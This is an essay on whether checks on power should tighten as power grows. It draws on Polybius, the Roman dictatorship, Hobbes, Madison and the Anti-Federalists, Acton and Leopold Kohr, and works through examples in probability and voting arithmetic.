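# Should power be limited in proportion to its scale? Checks on governments, on humanity's effect on the planet, and on powerful technologies

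## What it means to limit power in proportion to its scale

The idea that power should be limited in proportion to its scale combines two older ones, that rulers tend to abuse their position unless somebody can stop them, and that the danger grows with the amount of power. An emperor therefore needs firmer restraints than a village mayor. The Romans, and later the framers of the American constitution, worked on restraining governments. Since 1945 scientists, philosophers and officials have tried to apply the idea to nuclear weapons, humanity's effect on the climate and other species, large banks and online platforms, and lately artificial intelligence (AI). It does not always fit these cases well, because a government consists of people whom others can name, vote out, sue or disobey, while nobody is in charge of global warming.

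### Power over people, power over nature

Power here means the ability to impose outcomes on other people, whether or not they consent, or on the physical world. Some well-known definitions are narrower. In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined it as "the production of intended effects", which excludes unintended effects such as the climate warming caused by driving. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. That definition excludes power over nature, and it implies that power over people shrinks as soon as they can influence whoever holds it.

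Russell also separated power over human beings from power over dead matter and non-human life. He wrote mostly about power over human beings, but he thought the growth of power over matter through science was the chief cause of change in the modern world. Each kind of power can lead to the other. The owner of a dam, for example, has power over a river and, through it, over the people downstream. Some writers want a single principle for both kinds. In a 2021 article for Common Dreams, Richard Heinberg wrote that physical power and social power are each good only within checks and balances.

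Concentrated power belongs to one person, one body or a small group that can act as a unit. Aggregate power is the combined effect of many actors, none of whom decides the total. Both can be large, and both can be made up of small effects. When a social media company promotes or demotes one person's posts, little is at stake for that person, but Lazar points out that the company makes the same decision for everybody, and the sum can have a decisive effect on public debate. This power is concentrated because the company's managers could quickly change the total effect. The exhaust of a billion cars also consists of small effects that add up, but no driver controls the total.

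Power can also be concentrated even when it looks dispersed. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform decisions about detention before trial. Courts in many jurisdictions decide separately, but the chief executive of Northpointe, the firm that owns the program, could shift decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

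Limiting power in proportion to its scale requires measuring power, which is hard to do. Russell imagined two artists who each want to paint well and to get rich. If one manages only to paint well and the other only to get rich, there is no way to work out which has more power. Lazar distinguishes the degree of power (how much it alters a life), its scope (how many kinds of choice it touches) and its concentration (how few people hold it over how many), and one can rise without the others. Regulators instead use proxies they can count, such as a bank's assets, a platform's users or an AI model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

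### Four kinds of constraint

A ceiling limits how much anyone may hold or do. Because it applies whatever their motives, nobody has to judge whether they are trustworthy, but it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

A check is an arrangement that lets one actor stop, undo or punish another's use of power. Examples include courts that strike down decrees and parliaments that can refuse money. Political scientists use the term executive constraints for the limits that legislatures, courts and others place on a head of government. In a later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar notes that if A has power over B but B can force A to keep to the limits, then B also has power over A. So a check both reduces the ruler's power and creates a second power elsewhere, which may need watching too.

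Dispersal splits power among many holders so that none can dominate. Separation of powers gives lawmaking, enforcement and judging to different bodies. It is partly dispersal and partly a system of checks, since each body can usually obstruct the others in some way.

Liability lets people act as they like and makes them pay afterwards for the harm they cause. Strictly it is a late check, but it deserves separate treatment because it fails in its own way as scale grows. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), names four factors that decide between liability and safety rules set in advance: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. His earlier theoretical paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal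 Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little about the risks and the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when injurers may escape suit or lack the money to pay.

At large scale, the main problem with liability is that the damage can exceed what the responsible party can pay. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $100,000, a hundredth of the expected harm. A ruler who has shut the courts has no expected loss from liability.

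### Three readings of "in proportion"

On the mildest reading, the more power someone has over others, the stronger the justification they owe. Lazar holds that any power over others is objectionable until justified, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places them lower in a hierarchy and takes shared decisions away from them. Whoever holds power must justify what it is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. These demands grow with the stakes. If A has power over B only because B is in love with A, A has to meet almost no procedural requirements, while a state has to meet the strictest. The historian Lord Acton, in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, wrote in 1887 of a presumption against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". Such a presumption affects how suspicious people should be, but leaves open which institutions, if any, should act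 on the suspicion.

A more demanding reading is that the checks themselves should tighten as power grows. Laws do this through graded rules, whose demands rise in steps or continuously with the size or capability of whoever is regulated. Most graded rules rely on a threshold, a measured level above which a rule, or a stricter rule, applies.

The most radical reading is that power above some level should not exist at all, however good its holder or strict its supervision. The closest view in philosophy is limitarianism, a term Ingrid Robeyns coined for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of scarce and valuable goods. Most of the debate concerns wealth, but Robeyns (2023), in *Introducing the Philosophy of Limitarianism*, extends the view to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Limitarians disagree about whether the limit should be absolute (a fixed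 amount) or relative (a multiple of what others have). Plato proposed a relative limit in the *Laws*, where he held that nobody should own more than four times the poverty limit. Robeyns first favored an absolute limit but came to accept that the right kind depends on the reason for having one, and that protecting political equality from the rich calls for a relative limit.

The same choice arises with power. Someone who fears domination should care about relative power, because a strong state threatens its neighbours only to the extent that they are weaker. Absolute power should concern anyone who fears catastrophe, since a weapon that could kill everyone on a continent is no safer when every state has one. Planetary boundaries are absolute limits. Each is an estimate of how far a human pressure on the Earth can go before the risk of large-scale harm rises.

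The three readings have very different implications for a national tax office, which has power over nearly every adult in the country. If greater power only requires stronger justification, the office needs a good public purpose and a mandate from voters. If greater power also requires tighter checks, the office needs stronger auditors, appeals and courts than those that oversee a parking authority. If power on that scale should not exist, the office must be broken up, which few people who like the general slogan would accept.

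### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for limiting power in proportion to its scale runs as follows.

1. People who hold concentrated power tend to abuse it.
2. The harm from abuse grows with the scale of the power.
3. Checks have worked on governments: they have reduced abuse.
4. Other large powers, such as humanity's power over nature or the power that new technologies confer, are like governments in the ways that matter.

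Therefore those powers need checks too, and the larger they are, the stricter the checks should be.

The premises don't support the word "stricter." Even if checks reduce abuse by governments, tighter checks on a larger power may not do more good than harm, because power also does good. Lazar grants that it can protect the weak from the strong. An agency that needs six signatures to act will commit little abuse, but it will also fail to protect people. The argument for a graded rule requires the further premise that, as power grows, the harm extra checks prevent grows faster than the good they delay.

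The claim that these kinds of power are alike is the most open to objection. Checks on a government work because identifiable people hold the power and others are in a position to refuse them. Neither may be true of humanity as a whole. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued that modern technology calls for a new ethics of responsibility. *Ecopolitical Ethics, Part II*, a book chapter, criticises him on this point, for not identifying carefully which humans are responsible and for generalising from the modern West to "humanity" as such. If the criticism is right, climate warming is the sum of many acts, a few of them large and most of them innocent on their own, rather than an abuse of power by one giant agent. A ceiling on the total suits that situation better than a check does, but somebody has to enforce it, and an enforcer strong enough to bind everyone would hold the same kind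 of concentrated power that governments do.

### A thousand governors and one ruler

The second premise, that greater power can do greater harm, does not by itself show that greater power needs more restraint. Suppose a thousand governors each rule 1,000 people, while elsewhere a single ruler governs a million. Every ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning on their subjects and harming all of them. The governors act independently of one another.

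| | 1,000 governors, 1,000 people each | One ruler, 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims per year | 1,000 × 1% × 1,000 = 10,000 | 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |
| Yearly risk to each person | 1% | 1% |
| What most years look like | 4,000 to 16,000 victims | no victims |
| Chance that everyone is a victim in the same year | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 in 100 |

The single ruler's abuse is a thousand times larger than a governor's, but there are a thousand times fewer rulers to commit one. A subject who cares only about their own safety has no reason to prefer either country. The country with many governors has ten bad ones in an average year, while the country with one ruler usually has no abuse but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Scale alone therefore does not prove the case for stricter limits, which needs a further premise.

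One candidate is that the chance of abuse rises with power. If the ruler of a million people has a 3% chance of turning on them, the expected number of victims rises to 30,000 a year and the governors are plainly better. But the chance could also fall with power. A single ruler whom the whole country watches might have a chance of only 0.5%, which would halve the expected number to 5,000. We therefore need evidence on whether power makes abuse more or less likely. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues tested this on a very small scale by making 177 business students leaders of either one follower or three, with either three or four ways of splitting money. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, and leaders with more options took more for themselves. The number of people under a leader and the leader's freedom to act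 thus seem to be separate influences. But the fourth option also raised the most a leader could earn from €13.50 to €18.50, so freedom and temptation increased together, and results from leaders of three people may not hold for rulers of a million.

Another candidate is irreversible harm. Suppose that abuse means killing, and ignore births. After a century the expected number of survivors is again the same in both countries, about 366,000. Under the governors, about that many people will almost certainly be alive, in several hundred communities that can take in refugees and resettle the empty districts. Under the single ruler, there is a 37% chance that everyone is alive and a 63% chance that no one is. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors should still be indifferent. Preferring the governors requires believing that a 63% chance of losing everyone is worse than losing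 the same expected number of people district by district.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because total destruction also removes the future in which the rest could have recovered. They add that a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin may look reasonable each time it is taken, but with enough repetitions ruin becomes practically certain. They then treat the cost of ruin as infinite, so that no benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. Taken literally, this would rule out too much, since even a thousand separate governors have some chance of all abusing their power at once. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by counting some risks as practically zero. That seems sensible, but it makes the decision depend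 on the size of the probability again, rather than on the infinite cost.

Their account of interdependence is more useful here. Independent local harms average out, whereas linked ones can cascade, as they did among banks in 2008. Dispersing power therefore protects people only to the extent that its holders fail independently. The table assumes that the governors do. If all thousand belong to one party, or rely on one supplier's faulty software, their bad years coincide and the country is as exposed as it would be under one ruler.

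The last candidate is the absence of any outsider able to step in. In an average year, 990 governors behave well, and the victims of the other ten can flee to them or ask them for help. The subjects of the single ruler can only flee or seek help abroad. If the ruler is a world authority, meaning any body able to make binding decisions for all states on some matter, no state is outside its power, at least on that matter.

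How much this loss matters depends on how often outsiders help when they exist, and their record is poor. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) studied all 43 mass atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians. In 37% the perpetrators completed the violence as planned, in 26% somebody drove them from power by force, and in 37% they switched to a strategy that didn't rely on mass killing. Only four endings were due mainly to armed foreign intervention, and none to neutral peacekeepers. Speed is part of the problem, since the atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, against 7.3 for the rest, according to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*. *When states go bad* (Bellamy, 2015) similarly found that about half of mass killings by states end only when the perpetrators decide to stop, usually because they have got what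 they wanted.

These figures probably understate how much outsiders help, because the list includes only massacres with at least 50,000 deaths. It omits any that foreign pressure prevented or stopped at 5,000. Conley and Hazlett also found that foreign governments played a part in ending many massacres without invading, often by encouraging policy changes that reduced the killing.

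## Dividing the power of government, from Rome to 1788

Outsiders seldom rescue people from their own rulers, so those who fear power have mostly tried to check it from within, by dividing government among people who can obstruct one another. Polybius, a Greek whom the Romans held hostage in the second century BC, gave an early and detailed account of how this might work in Book 6 of his *Histories*. He wanted to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than fifty-three years, and he gave much of the credit to its constitution.

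### The Roman mixture

Polybius counted six kinds of government, three good and three corrupt. Kingship decays into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, and the overthrow of each corrupt form brings in the next good one. Polybius blamed the decay on inheritance. Early kings live much like everybody else and rule by consent. Their descendants, who find safety and food already provided, come to think that no one should deny them anything, until the noblest of their subjects conspire against them. The grateful people make the conspirators their leaders, and they govern well. But their sons, who have never known misfortune or equality, turn to greed and rape, so the people drive them out and govern themselves. Democracy lasts as long as some people remember oligarchy. By the grandchildren's time, rich men who want to dominate corrupt the voters with gifts, the voters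 grow used to living on other people's property, and violence follows until a new master takes power.

Polybius thought rulers go bad because they no longer have anyone to fear, and the size of the state plays no part in his account. He compared the vice in each simple constitution to rust in iron, which needs no outside cause. His remedy was to mix the three good forms of government so that each would keep the others from growing too strong. He thought the lawgiver Lycurgus had designed such a constitution for Sparta by reasoning, while the Romans had arrived at theirs through a long series of struggles and disasters.

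In Rome, the citizens elected two consuls every year, who led the armies with almost royal authority. But the senate controlled the armies' grain, clothing and pay, and could replace the consuls when their year ended. The people ratified or rejected the consuls' treaties and made them account for their conduct when they left office. The senate ran the treasury, but it could not investigate capital crimes against the state without the people's approval, and a single tribune, an official whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, could stop it from meeting. Ordinary citizens also depended on the senate. Many worked on public contracts, which the senate could extend or cancel, and senators judged most of the larger civil suits.

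Most of these checks worked because one part of the government controlled something another part needed. A general whose grain was cut off, for example, had to stop. Polybius argued that such a government could still act quickly, because fear made its parts cooperate when a foreign enemy threatened. When the danger passed and one part grew "out of proportion to the others", the rest pushed back. He was therefore concerned with the power of each part relative to the others. He did not object to Rome as a whole growing without limit, and rather admired it.

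Yet he did not expect the mixture to last. Once a state has no rivals left, he wrote, its citizens become extravagant and compete too fiercely for office, flattered crowds demand the largest share of everything, and the result is mob rule under the name of freedom. This prediction seems to conflict with his praise for the mixture's stability. *Polybius on the Roman Constitution*, a 1943 article, discusses the scholar Zancan's proposal that Polybius thought the mixture only relatively stable and never resolved the contradiction in his own mind. Competition for office did help to destroy the republic, as Polybius predicted, but it led to rule by generals rather than by the mob.

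### The dictator's six months

The Romans made one deliberate exception to this division of power. In an emergency a consul could name a dictator, who ranked above every other magistrate. The Byzantine chronicler Zonaras, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Zonaras 7.13 Part IV* (2016), wrote that a dictator could try and execute citizens, including senators, and that nobody could prosecute him or appeal against him. He needed a vote to draw public money, and he had to leave office within six months so that he would not spend long enough in "unmixed license" to want to become king. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* connects the limit to the power more directly. In it, a speaker opposing an extraordinary command for the general Pompey says that the ancestors restricted the office to some occasions and to six months because the dictator "held such power". The more powerful office thus had the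 shorter term, since a consul shared his authority with a colleague for a year, while a dictator held his alone for half as long.

The most admired dictator was Cincinnatus. According to Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, he was appointed for six months but resigned on the sixteenth day, after winning his war.

Both Dio and Zonaras wrote centuries after the events, and the ancient authors disagree about the details. Plutarch, in his life of *Fabius Maximus*, reported that the tribunes kept their office under a dictator, which leaves room for more resistance than Zonaras allowed. The six-month limit is also doubtful. The historian Mark Wilson, whose book on the office is reviewed in *Dictator* (2022), thinks the limit may have bound the first dictators, but that a custom of resigning once the task was done soon replaced it. Some dictators stayed longer than six months, but in the 66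 cases the reviewer counts, only one tried to stay beyond his mandate. Wilson attributes this to the dictator's position, alone before the whole community and without an army personally loyal to him. The reviewer finds the point about the army debatable. If Wilson is right, dictators gave up power mainly because they had no means of keeping it, and the time limit mattered less.

After the war with Hannibal the Romans stopped naming dictators for about 120 years and relied instead on generals with long overseas commands. By the first century BC some of these generals had personal armies, which earlier dictators had lacked. Sulla marched on Rome with his and, in 82 BC, had the citizens choose him as dictator for as long as he pleased. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, called the vote an "image and semblance of freedom" and described the result as the first unlimited dictatorship. To protect himself,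 Sulla settled the soldiers of twenty-three legions on land across Italy and freed more than 10,000 slaves of the men he had condemned, who took his family name and whom he could trust to obey him. He also barred tribunes from holding any later office, so that ambitious men avoided the one office whose holders could have obstructed him. In 79 BC, to general amazement, he resigned and walked about the forum as a private citizen.

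Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC and took it again the next year. In 46 BC he received it for ten years, and early in 44 BC without any end date. Plutarch's *Life of Caesar* calls this open tyranny, because his power was now permanent as well as unaccountable. Wilson reads the title more cautiously, as a right to continue for as long as Caesar saw fit. A group of senators killed him within weeks. His ally Mark Antony then abolished the dictatorship, but this made little difference. Caesar's heir Augustus turned the office down in 22 BC because he already ruled the empire by other means. The limits the Romans had placed on the office did not restrain a man with enough soldiers to rule without it.

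### Hobbes's objection

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nine years of civil war. He argued that the English would never have split into hostile camps if most of them had not first come to believe that the king, the Lords and the Commons each held part of the sovereign's powers. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, he described a state as an agreement in which people authorise one man, or one assembly, to act for all of them in return for peace and protection. He thought the sovereign's powers were useless if separated, because a sovereign who gives away command of the army cannot enforce his judges' rulings, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the army.

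Hobbes thus saw a defect in the arrangement that Polybius had praised, in which a general could not move without grain from the senate. When governments collapse from inside, he wrote in the chapter *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, the fault lies with the people who designed them. He considered a mixed government to be three factions under one name. He did not deny that an undivided sovereign could be cruel, but he thought that the worst any government does to its people in general hardly matters compared with the misery of a civil war.

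Polybius and Hobbes disagreed about what happens when the holders of divided powers reach a deadlock and nobody has the last word. Polybius expected them to fear one another and back down, whereas Hobbes expected a fight. Roman history gives some support to both, since several centuries of working compromise were followed by half a century of civil wars. Hobbes's English example is weaker than he made it seem, because Charles I had ruled without Parliament for eleven years before the crisis, and people fought partly over his claim to powers that he need not share. Political scientists did not begin to measure until the late twentieth century whether governments with strong checks break down more often. But Hobbes's objection does mean that anyone designing checks has to include a rule for ending a stalemate between two bodies that can stop each other.

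### Giving each branch a reason to resist

Polybius had balanced magistrates, nobles and common people. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu instead divided the work of government, through the separation of powers. He observed that anyone with power tends to abuse it until something stops him. If the same people write the laws and carry them out, they can write oppressive laws and apply them oppressively. A judge who also makes law can decide a case however he likes. Montesquieu's model was an idealised England, and he did not separate the powers completely. The executive could veto laws, and the legislature controlled the money and could examine how officials had carried out its laws.

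Forty years later, critics of the proposed American constitution said it violated Montesquieu's separation of powers, because the president would have a part in lawmaking and the Senate would try impeachments. James Madison answered them in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in New York under the name Publius. In *Federalist 47* he agreed that putting all powers in the same hands would be tyranny. But he read Montesquieu as objecting only when the same people hold the whole of more than one power. England itself mixed the powers, and so did the constitutions of the American states.

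Madison added in *Federalist 48* that writing down the boundaries between branches does not protect them. He called such clauses "parchment barriers" and cited the recent experience of two states. Virginia's constitution required separate branches, yet its legislature had decided matters that belonged to the courts and had begun directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an elected council reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and taken over executive powers. Two states are a small sample, but Madison did not think it was a coincidence that the legislature was at fault in both. In a republic the legislature has the people's confidence and controls the money, so he expected it to be the branch that took over the others' powers.

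His solution, in *Federalist 51* (6 February 1788), is to give the people in each branch the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for using them. The means include the veto and a salary that Congress cannot cut to punish them. The motive is ordinary ambition, because the scheme is meant to work with people who are no better than average. An official who wants to matter will defend the powers of his office, since his own importance depends on them.

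Madison then argued that the defences must be "commensurate to the danger of attack", and that the branches are not equally dangerous. He would split the legislature, the strongest branch, into two houses with different methods of election and as little in common as possible. He would strengthen the executive because it is weaker. He rejected an absolute veto, though it seemed the natural defence, because a president might lack the nerve to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. The constitution gave the president a veto that two-thirds of each house can override.

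This comes closer than anything in Polybius to the idea that checks should tighten as power grows, but it differs from a modern graded rule because Madison ranked the branches only once, by judgement, and built the ranking into the structure. Nobody measures the branches afterwards, and no threshold subjects a branch to stricter checks if it becomes the strongest.

### What a veto is worth in votes

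The numbers for today's Congress follow from Article I of the constitution, with 435 representatives and 100 senators. They assume that everyone votes.

| How a bill becomes law | House votes | Senate votes | President | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the president's signature | 218 | 51 | signs | 270 |
| Over a veto | 290 | 67 | refuses | 357 |

The vice president can break a 50–50 tie in the Senate. These are the constitutional minimums, but the Senate's own rules on ending debate have long raised the number of votes needed for most bills to 60.

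A presidential veto raises the number of votes needed to pass a bill by 72 in the House and 16 in the Senate. To uphold a veto, the president needs 146 representatives or 34 senators. So the president and 34 senators can stop a bill that the other 502 elected federal officials want. Those senators could in principle come from the seventeen least populous states, which held about 7% of the population of the fifty states at the 2020 census, though small states such as Vermont and Wyoming rarely vote alike.

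The override gives the president and Congress a rule for ending a stalemate, as Hobbes would have asked. It also favours whoever wants to keep things as they are. That suited Madison, who wanted the veto to help the president, as the weaker branch, stop an overbearing legislature from taking new powers. But the veto also protects the president when the presidency has become the stronger branch and acts first, using authority that an earlier Congress handed over. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to build a border wall with money that Congress had not granted for it. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Courts could still have ruled against him, but Congress needed far more votes to take the power back than it would have needed to refuse it in the first place.

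### The quarrel over size

Madison's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, objected to ratification on more basic grounds. They argued that no arrangement of branches could keep a government of that size free. Brutus, whose identity is still uncertain, made this case in *Brutus I* on 18 October 1787. He took from Montesquieu the view that republics survive only in small territories, and added that the Greek and Roman republics had been small and became tyrannies once they conquered large territories.

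Brutus's reasons are stronger than his historical evidence. He argued that citizens of a republic control their rulers through representatives, who must know what the citizens think. The United States already had nearly three million people and could hold more than ten times as many. An assembly large enough to represent them all faithfully would be too large to do business, and a smaller one would not know what they thought. Its members would come from regions with different climates, customs and interests, and would spend their time quarrelling. Citizens would not know their distant rulers well enough to trust them, so the government would need an army to enforce its laws. High officials would have great patronage and be too far away for citizens to hold them to account. Brutus also feared that the step could not be reversed. People often increase their rulers' powers, he wrote, but rulers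 hardly ever agree to reduce them. Cincinnatus and Sulla were exceptions, though Sulla gave up power only after using it to kill many of his opponents.

Five weeks later, in *Federalist 10*, Madison used diversity as an argument for a large republic. He feared factions, meaning groups, whether a minority or a majority, whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the common good. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty or giving everybody the same opinions, so he looked for ways to limit the effects. Voters can defeat a minority faction, so the danger is a majority faction, which forms more easily in a small republic. Suppose that 60% of a state's 300,000 people are debtors who want to cancel all debts. They can pass the law there, but if the movement has not spread, those 180,000 people are only 6% of a union of three million. Even if people elsewhere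 share the wish, distance and mutual distrust make it harder for them to act together. Madison added that a larger republic offers more good candidates for each seat, and that bribery and trickery work less well on a large electorate.

Brutus feared rulers whom the people could no longer control, while Madison feared what the people themselves might do to a minority. Both could be right, since growth could protect minorities from majorities while making officials harder to control. Madison partly conceded Brutus's point, admitting that representatives with too many constituents would know too little about local conditions, and he proposed leaving local matters to the states. Brutus was right about the arithmetic. The constitution allowed no more than one representative for every 30,000 people, and at the 2020 census the average was about 761,000. Returning to one per 30,000 would require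 a House of about 11,000 members. In the twentieth century the economist Leopold Kohr revived the case for small states on broader grounds.

Madison's expectations about factions were only partly borne out. He thought a large republic would resist local oppression, and the national government did eventually act against slavery and, later, the exclusion of Black citizens from voting in the South, though ending slavery took a civil war. But for decades southern senators blocked federal civil rights bills that had majority support. Madison had assumed that a minority faction would lose the vote, but the government he helped design has so many points of obstruction that a minority unable to pass national laws can still keep the national government from interfering with what it does at home.

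## The claim that danger grows with power, 1887 to 1962

Madison ranked the branches of a single government by strength and put the heaviest restraints on the strongest. Later writers wanted a rule for power of any kind, and several held that power becomes more dangerous as it grows.

### Judging popes and kings

Lord Acton is the best known of those who claimed that danger grows with power, and his presumption against the powerful came out of a quarrel over a book review. In 1887 Acton, a liberal Catholic, wrote a critical review of two volumes on the popes by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who also edited the journal due to print it. Creighton objected to parts of the review, and Acton replied on 5 April. He wrote that popes had built a system of persecution from the thirteenth century, with its own tribunal, officials and laws, yet Creighton had described the later medieval papacy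 as tolerant and enlightened.

Acton also refused to judge popes and kings as Creighton did, "unlike other men, with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He presumed against them, and more strongly the more power they had, because the judgment of historians has to make up for the lack of a verdict in court. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse.

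Acton's famous sentence is part of an argument about how to weigh evidence. He gave two reasons for his presumption against the powerful. The first is that holding power makes people worse. The second is that courts seldom reach the powerful, which would justify the presumption even if power had no effect on character. Acton pointed out that Creighton would hang an obscure man like Ravaillac, who murdered Henry IV of France. But if the stories were true, Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III had ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. Neither monarch stood trial, and Acton would have hanged them higher than Ravaillac.

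Creighton replied within days. He conceded that Sixtus IV, the pope who authorised the Spanish Inquisition, deserved more blame than he had given him. He also agreed that people in power usually behave worse than most people, but unlike Acton he thought this was because rulers act for the forces behind them. He thought no one was more constrained by his office than a pope. So the two men disagreed partly about how much power a pope really had. If Sixtus had merely signed what popes routinely signed, as Creighton had first supposed, a better pope might have signed it too. Acton answered that anyone who authorises a crime shares the guilt.

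Acton's evidence was a list of crimes by people in high places. He did not count the rulers who committed no murders, or ask what ordinary people would have done with the same opportunities. Psychologists took up that second question only in the 1970s. According to VQR, Acton's belief that historians must pass moral judgement set him apart from the leading historians of his own generation and later ones. Herbert Butterfield, in a text on the online library Eliohs, found "too much zest" in Acton's wish that no wrongdoer should escape the penalty of history.

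That penalty is also a weak check. It usually comes after the ruler is dead, and it can deter only rulers who care what people will think of them. Acton's letter also gives no way to tell how much power is too much.

### Kohr's critical mass

Leopold Kohr, an Austrian-born economist who left Europe in 1938, argued in *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957, online at The Anarchist Library) that anyone with enough power will sooner or later abuse it. Countries with very different religions, ideologies and levels of culture had all committed massacres and started wars, so he reasoned that none of those things could be the cause. He concluded that these countries shared the power to do it.

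Kohr compared power to uranium, which explodes only when enough of it comes together. The critical amount of power is whatever makes its holder believe that nobody can retaliate. Prison guards have it over prisoners, and soldiers have it for a few hours in a captured town. Kohr had it himself as a boy, when a hailstorm broke some of his family's windows and he went outside and smashed more with pebbles, sure that his parents would blame the weather. He was wrong, because they found the pebbles on the bedroom floor. Acton thought that power gradually changes a person's character, but Kohr thought that most people behave well only because they could not get away with behaving badly.

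He applied the same reasoning to war, arguing that a nation turns aggressive when its leaders think it is stronger than any combination of states that might oppose it. Population matters most in the long run, but density, efficient administration and fast transport can make a small country more powerful than a large one, as Britain was compared with India. Distance weakens power, which let the American colonists challenge Britain.

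Kohr's critical size therefore depends on how much power a state's opponents can muster. Suppose four states have populations of 50, 30, 20 and 10 million and are otherwise alike. The largest faces a possible coalition of 60 million, so on Kohr's account it should stay peaceful. If the state with 20 million stays neutral, the coalition shrinks to 40 million and the largest state becomes an aggressor, although nothing about it has changed. Kohr explained the Korean War this way. He thought the North's attack became inevitable once the United States withdrew from the South, because the same northern army was now strong enough.

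### More police or smaller units

The usual way to keep power below the critical point, Kohr wrote, is to build up a controlling power, such as a police force, until it matches the power it has to control. He thought this worked in small communities but was difficult and dangerous in large ones. A very large crowd can turn violent faster than any police force can react, and a police force strong enough to restrain a huge society has itself reached the critical amount of power, so it may replace the cruelty of the mob with that of a police state. He made the same complaint about the Cold War, warning that the explosion could just as easily come from the United States as from the Soviet Union it was containing.

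The remaining option was to make the units smaller. Kohr wanted to break up cities as large as Chicago and divide the great powers of Europe into states such as Burgundy, Bavaria, Scotland and Venice. Because Spain and Poland would then be much larger than their new neighbours, he proposed dividing them too.

This extra step exposes a gap in Kohr's argument. If the danger comes from one state outweighing all the others, states need to be equal but not necessarily small. Five equal states of 40 million people meet his condition as well as 200 states of one million. To prefer the 200, he also had to claim that small states do less damage when they fight. His example was a medieval war in which the Duke of Tyrol attacked the Margrave of Bavaria over a stolen horse. It lasted two weeks, killed one man and emptied the cellar of an inn. He gave no date for it.

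Kohr's own first chapter describes atrocities in Italy when it was divided into the kind of small states he wanted to bring back. Ezzelino da Romano, a thirteenth-century tyrant, trapped 11,000 soldiers from Padua, and only 200 of them survived his prisons. In 1512 a papal army sacked Prato, near Florence, and killed about 5,600 people. These cases support Kohr's view that people abuse power when nobody can retaliate, but they also suggest that a small state can give a tyrant enough immunity to do so.

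His statistics have a similar weakness. Statisticians could predict Chicago's crimes for the next thirty days, including about 15 murders, and Kohr took this as a sign that the city's size was producing them. But large totals are nearly always predictable. Chicago had about 3.6 million people in 1950, so 15 murders a month amounted to 5 a year for every 100,000 residents. If the city were split into 360 towns of 10,000 people with the same murder rate, each town would have a murder about once every two years. Nobody could predict when a particular town would have one, yet the total would still be 15 a month. Kohr needed to show that the rate per person rises with size. His remark that police forces have to grow faster than the population is more relevant, though larger police forces may also reflect larger budgets.

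In *Critical Size & The Breakdown of Nations*, Kohr replied to people who called his theory simplistic, materialist, determinist, reactionary or impractical. He cheerfully admitted that it was simple, and said the same of Marx and Freud. To the charge of determinism, he answered that a person may always feel amorous after two martinis, but nothing compels anyone to drink them. Likewise, a society that knows what size does to it can decide not to grow. This is a fair answer, since a theory can predict the effects of a condition without implying that the condition is inevitable.

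Kohr was less convincing about whether great powers could be broken up. His precedents included the Vatican's network of small bishoprics and the 105 economic regions into which Khrushchev divided the Soviet Union in 1957. In both cases a central authority did the dividing and stayed in charge, and Khrushchev's successors abolished the regions in 1965. Breaking up a great power against its will would take a stronger power, which is what Kohr wanted to avoid. He answered "No!" in the chapter of *The Breakdown of Nations* called "But Will It Be Done?"

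Solari (2020), in *Leopold Kohr theorist of economic decentralisation*, reports that the political scientists Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte later found Kohr's theory of size ridiculously oversimplified, though Solari thinks Kohr's economics deserves more attention. A more basic problem is that Kohr could explain away almost any single case. He admitted that the United States, perhaps the strongest country on earth, was not the chief aggressor, but said its state of mind had not yet caught up with its strength. If a weak country attacked a strong one, he could say that its leaders had misjudged. Testing the theory therefore requires looking at many wars at once.

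### What the record of wars shows

Small and Singer, in *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965* (1970), listed 93 international wars that each killed more than 1,000 people in battle. Much of what they found fits Kohr's claim that danger grows with power. Every major power fought, while 77 of the 144 states fought no international war. England and France fought the most, at 19 wars each. In the 19 wars between a major and a minor power, the major power struck first 18 times and won 17 of those 18.

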